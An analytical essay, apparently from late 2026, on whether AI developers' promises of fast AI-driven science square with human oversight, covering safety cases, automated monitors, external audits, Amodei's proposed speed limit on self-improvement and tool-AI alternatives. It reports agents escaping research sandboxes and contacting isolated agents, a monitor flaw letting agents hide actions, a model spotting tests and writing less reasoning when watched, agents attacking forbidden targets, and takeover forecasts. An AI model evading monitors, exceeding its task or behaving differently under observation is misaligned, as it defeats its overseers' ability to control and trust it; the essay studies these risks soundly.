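On 28 September, during that month's pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, it said, this would be a safety case, which Google already reviews before releasing certain models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. OpenAI's proposal would require the argument for safety earlier, during training, when a developer knows least about the model's aims and an agent may already have tools.

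A safety case for a training run might claim that no agent in the run could cause serious harm outside its environment. Three claims could support this: the agents have no route to the internet, the monitor covers every action, and staff can stop the run before an agent does much damage. Each would need evidence, such as the results of a team's attempts to break out. This structure lets a reviewer see how the conclusion is affected when evidence fails. If somebody found a way to hide actions from the monitor, the second claim would fail, and the developer would have to stop the run or show that the remaining claims were enough to support the conclusion.

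OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unpredicted behaviour. thezvi, who is often critical of the company, didn't know whether the proposal would be enough, but thought implementing it fully would be a large improvement on current practice.

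By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and again before public release. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. Its own advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. People at OpenAI therefore still make one important decision, which is whether training should go ahead. But they are judging their own company's evidence and face commercial pressure to accept it.

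### Whether an automated monitor counts as oversight

Developers have a good argument that automated monitoring counts as human oversight. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that having people check an agent's actions by hand "almost certainly won't scale", and gave the example of a reviewer facing 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. An automated monitor reads everything, whereas busy people approve much of what reaches them without comment, as the software company with the growing review queue found. People also write the monitor's rules, receive its most serious alerts and can shut the agents down.

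OpenAI's November measures amount to human supervision, and staff can now intervene faster than they could in the summer. Under the company's August rules, the system aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging something suspicious. If staff could not confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the activity. An agent could do a lot in that hour. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the November measures stop a run automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a model's output in research runs within 35 seconds of giving the order.

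One objection is that people can intervene only in what the monitor notices. Before training resumed in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They escaped, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the flaws. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That is useful evidence for the monitors, but there may still be a route that takes some effort to find, and OpenAI's later models will probably be better at finding one.

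thezvi makes a different objection to the July account of the long-running model, comparing repeated fixes of the latest problem to sitting on a time bomb. Each fix removes a failure that people have seen. If a model learns to avoid only those failures, its record improves while the remaining failures become harder to see. OpenAI could reply that its tests now look for kinds of behaviour and not just single incidents. In one test based on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went after forbidden targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But GPT-6.1 Astra, the next model in the line, then got worse at staying within its task, so progress on one model doesn't reliably carry over to the next. The company itself says that its monitors "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable.

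Monitoring does not cover scientific judgement. A monitor can stop an agent from tampering with a training run, but an agent that follows every rule while pursuing a worthless question will never trigger an alert. A laboratory could therefore monitor all its agents perfectly and still have handed over the direction of its research to them.

Outsiders have evaluated OpenAI's monitoring system once. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to the company, with access to its internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. They assessed the system as it was on 21 July, before OpenAI had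 finished expanding it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the repairs.

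## Whether fast science and human oversight can be combined

Anyone who doubts that the developers can keep both promises can put the case in three lines:

1. AI can deliver science at the promised speed only if it acts without human direction.
2. The developers themselves say that AI acting without human direction is dangerous.
3. They will therefore have to give up either the speed or the human control.

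The argument also depends on the assumption that nobody will have made autonomous AI safe by the time the promised cures should arrive. Aircraft would be dangerous without decades of safety engineering, but manufacturers did that engineering and now sell them. A developer could likewise make autonomous AI safe before using it.

The claim about speed may be false for laboratory work. In the laboratory project worked out earlier, handing AI the decisions made the project only 1.3 times faster, and none of the well-known results of 2026 needed AI to choose its own question. In the computing project, it made the work almost six times faster, provided that chips weren't scarce. Autonomy may therefore matter to medicine mainly through AI research, if cures depend on models that people can't build in time while making the decisions themselves. Τα Νέα's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Alexandr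 Wang, who leads AI at Meta, predicted in late November that AI could come to automate research and improve itself, and that it would speed up research in other fields.

The developers' warnings are narrower than the argument suggests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described models that build their own successors with no human intervention or understanding, and called this "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) that people should control the development of AI "not just in name but in actual fact". The physics professor in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) called full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". All three were talking about AI that builds AI. The medical promises are about AI that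 acts as a virtual biologist, and none of the safety policies treats letting such an AI choose a protein as dangerous in itself.

Keeping people in charge doesn't remove every danger the developers describe, though. Anthropic's policy also requires extra safeguards once AI has doubled the pace of progress, whoever chooses the experiments. Hyperdimensional notes that shortly before METR published its findings, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. At the time, people at Anthropic were still making the main choices.

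### Supervision in place of direction

Science has never needed one person to approve every step. A foundation that funds a cancer laboratory picks scientists with good records, lets them choose which proteins to study, reads their reports, and stops the money if something looks wrong. Regulators require trials before any drug reaches the public. Defenders of the developers can argue that AI laboratories need the same arrangement with faster inspectors. Software can check every action, and staff can halt a run within seconds. This slows research much less than making agents wait for a scientist to approve each experiment.

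But a foundation knows a good deal about the scientists it supervises. They have reputations to lose, their colleagues can judge their work, and they can't run ten thousand experiments between two reports. People who supervise an AI system have to rely on how it behaves in tests and on the reasoning it writes down, and both have become less reliable. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes safety tests in which OpenAI's Astra could tell around half the time that somebody was testing it. When the testers told Astra that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The power to stop a system at any moment is of limited use if its supervisors can't tell when they should stop it.

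In medicine, clinical trials give supervisors a check that doesn't depend on the AI's honesty. A drug that an agent found for bad reasons still has to work in patients. AI research has no equivalent check, and its product is the next system that people will have to supervise. Supervising AI without directing it is therefore a much better way to combine speed with oversight in drug research than in AI research.

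### Delegating every science except AI research

If the danger lies in AI that builds AI, a developer could keep people in charge of AI development and let AI run research in fields such as chemistry. Ball makes the most developed case for this division. He distinguishes "weak recursion", in which a technology is a key input into its own production, from a stronger kind. He points out that AI companies have used AI to improve AI for years, and he wants laws against only the narrow risk of letting AI control the development of its successors with little practical oversight. He fears that broader rules, motivated by a general fear of recursive self-improvement, could ban progress in fields such as biomedicine. On his account, people can keep control of the AI companies without giving up any medical research.

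Ball has an interest in the outcome, since broader rules would restrict his employer. But existing safety policies draw the line roughly where he does, and a drug company that follows them could let agents run most of a project.

The July attack on Hugging Face counts against this line, because the agents were taking a cybersecurity test, not building AI. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Agents searching for a drug could do the same if they had the same faults and access.

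Developers can reduce that risk by isolating agents, as OpenAI now does during training. Agents in a biology laboratory are harder to isolate than agents in training, because they need to order chemicals, book equipment and consult outside databases. Delegating research in the other sciences therefore requires much of the same containment and monitoring as delegating AI research. It doesn't require a scientist to choose each protein, so this reply weakens the charge of inconsistency for medicine, even though it understates the danger.

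### Autonomy after alignment

A developer can also say that its warnings are about today's systems and its promises about later ones. This is consistent in the same way as testing a new drug on a few volunteers before giving it to thousands. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to expect more autonomy as trust grows. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told the Guardian in late 2025 that humanity would have to decide between 2027 and 2030 how much autonomy to give AI over its own development. Qubit's *Megnyomnád a gombot, ami bekapcsolja az önfejlesztő mesterséges intelligenciát?* (2025) quotes him calling this autonomy in some ways the biggest risk, because it means letting AI loose. If it went well, he expected people to be healthier and more prosperous.

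Amodei's forecast about disease has a date, but there is none for solving alignment. Counted from September 2026, his 5 to 10 years end between 2031 and 2036. If, for illustration, the cures need five years of research by autonomous AI, developers would have to solve alignment by 2031 to meet the later date, and would have to have solved it already to meet the earlier one. This difficulty disappears if the cures can come from research that people direct, but then developers don't need to promise autonomy.

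Developers also have no agreed way of recognising when alignment is solved, and this is harder when models can detect that they are being tested. Some researchers think there is very little time left to find one. After METR's November findings, Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, warned in a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. thezvi considers losing control during 2027 possible but unlikely. A developer who is serious about "later" would have to hold back for as long as the work takes, but Amodei regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

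### Alignment research by automated researchers

OpenAI's answer is to have automated researchers help solve alignment. One strength of this idea is that much of alignment research is work that agents already do well, such as building tests, running experiments and trying many variations of a method. Another is that people don't have to trust a researcher whose work they can check. In Anthropic's project on weak supervisors and strong models, the agents did far better than the two human researchers, although the agents had far more hours.

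Critics call the plan circular, because people would have to trust an AI system to accept its evidence that AI can be trusted. OpenAI could reply that people could align a modest system well enough to check its work, use it to examine a slightly stronger one, and continue upwards, much as engineers once used crude lathes to make the parts for more accurate ones. This would not be circular, because at each step people would rely on a system they already had evidence about.

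The comparison works only while people can measure the improvement. An engineer can measure a part from the new lathe with a gauge, and mathematicians can use Lean to verify a proof that none of them understands. Alignment has no such checker, and the agents' result in Anthropic's project did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. A misaligned AI doing the research might also produce work that passed every available check and left a flaw in its successor. The plan becomes circular once people can no longer judge the work without relying on the system that did it, and nobody knows how far away that point is.

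OpenAI's reason also depends on what developers ask the agents to do. A system that can do alignment research can also do research on making models more capable, and competition pushes developers toward the second use. In July, Anthropic used only a small share of its AI research computing power for safety work. The plan would be more convincing if each new model had to work on safety before it worked on its successor, and Amodei has proposed a law that would have roughly this effect.

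### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei published *Part 2* on 30 November 2026 as an outline for American legislation. In June he had asked for mandatory tests of the risks from automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The outline has five principles and, according to Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026), would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic has taken some steps of its own, which Amodei calls experiments.

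| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's nearest voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment when a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes Risk Reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or internal training | Paused general release of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse |
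| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors with employee-like access | Has admitted six METR researchers since mid-October |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to improve later ones | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past set levels of ability without matching safety | Delayed pretraining of its next model from November to at least January |

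Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have long used models to filter data or make their chips run more efficiently. At the other is what he calls "full RSI", the fully autonomous version, which he called dangerous. His speed limit would draw a line between them. During the waiting period, a frontier model with significantly greater abilities "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". The period would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

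NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) adds that he would allow narrow exceptions for safety and alignment testing. Under Anthropic's 14-day version, safety and security staff can use a new model immediately. As worded, the ban also doesn't apply to other sciences, so a company could use a new model for cancer research the day its training ended.

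Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away. The comparison fits, because a wait would slow research without stopping it. If a company finished a new model every 180 days, and each model made research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, staff would keep using the previous model during the wait and lose only the new model's extra speed. Research that would have taken 180 days would take about 185 with a 14-day wait, 200 with a 60-day wait and 210 with a 90-day wait.

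If models became able to produce a successor in a week, the same rule would restrict them far more, because no model could contribute to the next one until its own wait was over. A chain in which each model helps to build the next might otherwise have 52 links a year. It could have at most six with a 60-day wait, four with a 90-day wait, and 26 with Anthropic's 14-day wait.

The rule limits how fast AI can improve itself, but it doesn't require people to make the decisions. After the wait, a company could let a model choose every experiment and judge every result, if the tests and thresholds under the other principles allowed it. Amodei says that the limit would keep people in the loop. It would give them time to test and understand a model, which is a form of supervision, but human direction would still be optional. The rule's effect would also depend on how an agency defined "significantly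 greater" abilities, since under some definitions a company might advance in many small steps and never have to wait.

### What critics say about the speed limit

The gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends drew the most criticism. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he has said that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) multiplied the 14 days by six, his generous guess at the number of model generations left before Anthropic could no longer stop its own AI, to get 84 days. He assumed no progress during the waits. If the previous model kept working, as in the example above, six waits would gain only about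 28 days.

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop on its own. He thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Amodei replies in *Part 2* that several companies can build powerful AI, so the risk depends on how they build it, and that Anthropic can pull the others towards better practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says that those companies then nearly always take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top", and admits that it works best for the company in the lead and that leading speeds up the whole field.

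thezvi, the pen name of the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, thinks that this concession undermines the strategy. Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to lead the race on safety, its rivals have to run both races, and the standard at the "top" is in his view still far too low. He also objects that Amodei asserts that careful engineering can make the risks very small and never argues for it. Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe that AI can't be built safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how he would find out. He asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. The answer would show whether Amodei objects to pausing itself or only to pausing alone.

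On the legislation, thezvi agrees with much of what Amodei proposes, including that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, but he has doubts about enforcement. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little, and he accuses Anthropic of already writing one safety document for California's law and another that it actually follows. Mandatory tests would have the same weakness unless failing them had consequences.

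The embedded evaluators matter because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a company is keeping to a waiting period, which requires checking which model wrote which code. Amodei modelled the role on the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as finished models. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* says that they could publish their findings independently, subject to limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. thezvi praises the commitment but says that it hasn't fully held up in practice, because even companies with nothing shameful to hide have trade secrets. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November assessment support his point.

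Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports further objections. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says that the proposal would let companies get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement and that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can reliably judge a model's future dangers case by case, and fear that companies would continue as before with official approval. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts Anthropic's sincerity. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Bullock's objection is the easiest to test, because Congress can write a bill based on Amodei's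 proposals and see whether Anthropic supports it.

### Whether the disease forecast changed

Amodei opens *Part 2* with his early career as a biologist and his hope that AI would speed up the search for treatments. He expects benefits at least as great as he first imagined. He also restates his commitment to a future of "medical and scientific miracles", in a passage that Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος quotes in Greek. He gives no date in either place and does not estimate how slower frontier development would affect the timing. In an investor video earlier the same month, Anthropic still promised that four major diseases would be gone in less than a decade.

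Slowing down might well delay the cures. In September Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability. If the cures depend on those models and nothing else makes up the time, his forecast of 5 to 10 years becomes 6 to 12. The legal waiting period alone would cause a far smaller delay. In the example above, a 90-day wait delayed each generation of models by 30 days, which is little compared with the years that clinical trials take. Amodei could probably keep his forecast with a minor adjustment if it assumes steady, human-directed progress, but not if it depends on the runaway loop that the control rod exists to prevent.

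On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed a cap on AI abilities. 凤凰网's *美国巨头“摔杯为号”！同意推迟模型训练，人类应该拿回AI的控制权了* (2026) reports that Amodei would restrict the process of AI research, while OpenAI's leaders would restrict the abilities of the resulting models. They suggest measuring ability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The cap would also hold back a model used only for work on disease, so it could set medicine back more than Amodei's wait would.

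### Science from systems that are not agents

These proposals keep agents and restrain them. Some researchers would rather get the science from systems that don't act at all.

Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues set out the most detailed design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Each answer comes with a probability, so the system can consider several theories when the evidence doesn't settle which is right. Bengio's team would train the system to explain what it observes rather than to imitate or please people, which they consider likely ways for a model to pick up aims of its own, such as self-preservation.

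A biologist could ask such a system how likely it is that blocking a certain protein kills a certain tumour cell, or which of ten experiments would best separate two explanations. She would then decide whether to run an experiment. The design therefore keeps human direction almost by definition, and should be able to deliver much of the human-directed speedup. The biologist, or some other software, would still have to do the work that agents now do. Bengio's team also suggested using the system to guard agents by estimating the chance that an agent's next action causes harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. Bengio has since founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. The 2025 paper was a research plan, so it contained no results to compare with those of agents.

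Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, made the political case for what he calls tool AI in an essay the same year. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and expert-level intelligence in one system. AlphaFold is extremely good at one task but has neither generality nor autonomy. Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power that companies can use to train and run the largest systems, and to make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties. He argues that tools could still provide most of what people want from AI, including medical progress. His institute has become more confrontational since then. In November it published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

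Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued more directly against full autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), seventeen months before OpenAI's agents broke into their company. They ranked systems by how much control the user hands over, from a model that only processes text to one that writes and runs its own code without limits set by people. They found that the risks to people grew as users gave up more control, and that benefits such as efficiency did not justify full autonomy. In one of their examples, American warning computers mistakenly reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles one night in 1980. The military discovered the mistake because people compared the report with other sources.

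Mitchell and her colleagues would still allow agents that leave people some control. Read literally, however, their limit differs from the line between AL4 and AL5. They could count a coding agent as fully autonomous if it can write and run any program, even if a scientist had chosen the problem and would judge the result. They argue about risk in general and do not estimate how much their limit would slow science.

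### Why tools tend to become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen had already made the main objection to tool AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argues that a company that lets an AI system act for itself will be faster and cheaper than one using a tool, which has to wait for someone to read its advice and act on it. He also argues that a system that can choose which data to look at, how long to think and which experiment to run will learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever people give it. Agents should therefore end up better than tools even at answering questions, the job people wanted tools for.

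In the two worked projects, removing scientists from the decisions saved far more time in computing research than in the laboratory, so a company that insisted on tools rather than autonomous agents would struggle to compete mainly in computing research. The competitive pressure Gwern describes is therefore strongest in AI research, where the developers most fear autonomy, and weakest in the medical work they use to justify the risk. The argument about intelligence is, so far, less convincing for research decisions, because in Anthropic's test of researchers' next steps, its best model did better than the researchers mostly where they had chosen badly.

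Tools are also easy to turn into agents. A short program could repeatedly query a Scientist AI for the most informative experiment, send the answer to a laboratory robot and return the result, with nobody directing the research. This loop might still be safer than today's agents, because the Scientist AI would have no aims of its own, but the loop would pursue whatever goal its author set. Bengio's design therefore protects people better against an AI with bad motives than against a company that rushes its research.

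Gwern was predicting what people will choose when nothing stops them, so rules could still change the choice. Companies can't easily make such rules for themselves. 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Τα Νέα reports Reuters' view that the 14-day wait reflects investors' pressure on Anthropic to release profitable models. That pressure is real but hard to measure, and Anthropic's shares rose about 5% on the day Amodei announced the delays. 凤凰网 reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, has credited recursive self-improvement for some of Gemini's recent gains and its faster releases.

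Competition between countries limits what a law could do. Parekh reports that, according to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another or 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of the lead over China if China didn't slow down too. Amodei proposes tightening export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China, and thezvi thinks the American lead leaves more room for caution than Amodei allows. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed permanently banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until federal rules exist. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) notes that President Trump could veto any bill.

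### The version of the charge that survives

Promising fast science does not, in general, contradict a commitment to human oversight. Nobody has shown that fast science needs AI to choose the problems and judge the results, and the developers' warnings are mostly about AI that builds AI. A company can promise faster drug discovery and still refuse to let its models design their own successors.

The charge still applies to a promise that has a date and depends on much better models. Amodei originally estimated what would happen after the arrival of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. He now says that the industry should slow the arrival of such systems, that the fastest way of building them is dangerous, and that the law should prevent it. He also still expects the cures within the original 5 to 10 years. These statements can all be true, because the models may still arrive soon enough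 by the slower route. METR found that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while people still made the choices, which is some evidence that they could. But the safety proposals are now specific enough to affect the date, and Amodei has not said by how much.

OpenAI is less exposed because it has promised less. It gives a date for an automated researcher, March 2028, but none for a cure, and it says that proceeding depends on preserving human control. If it couldn't meet that condition in time, it could miss the date without contradicting its statements, but the harder test will be whether it is willing to.

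Anthropic could answer the charge by giving two dates for its medical forecast, one that assumes the 60-to-90-day limit and human direction of AI research, and one that assumes neither. Most people would probably accept a one-year delay for the sake of safety, but if the dates were twenty years apart, the promise of cures within a decade would depend on the kind of AI development that Amodei wants to outlaw.
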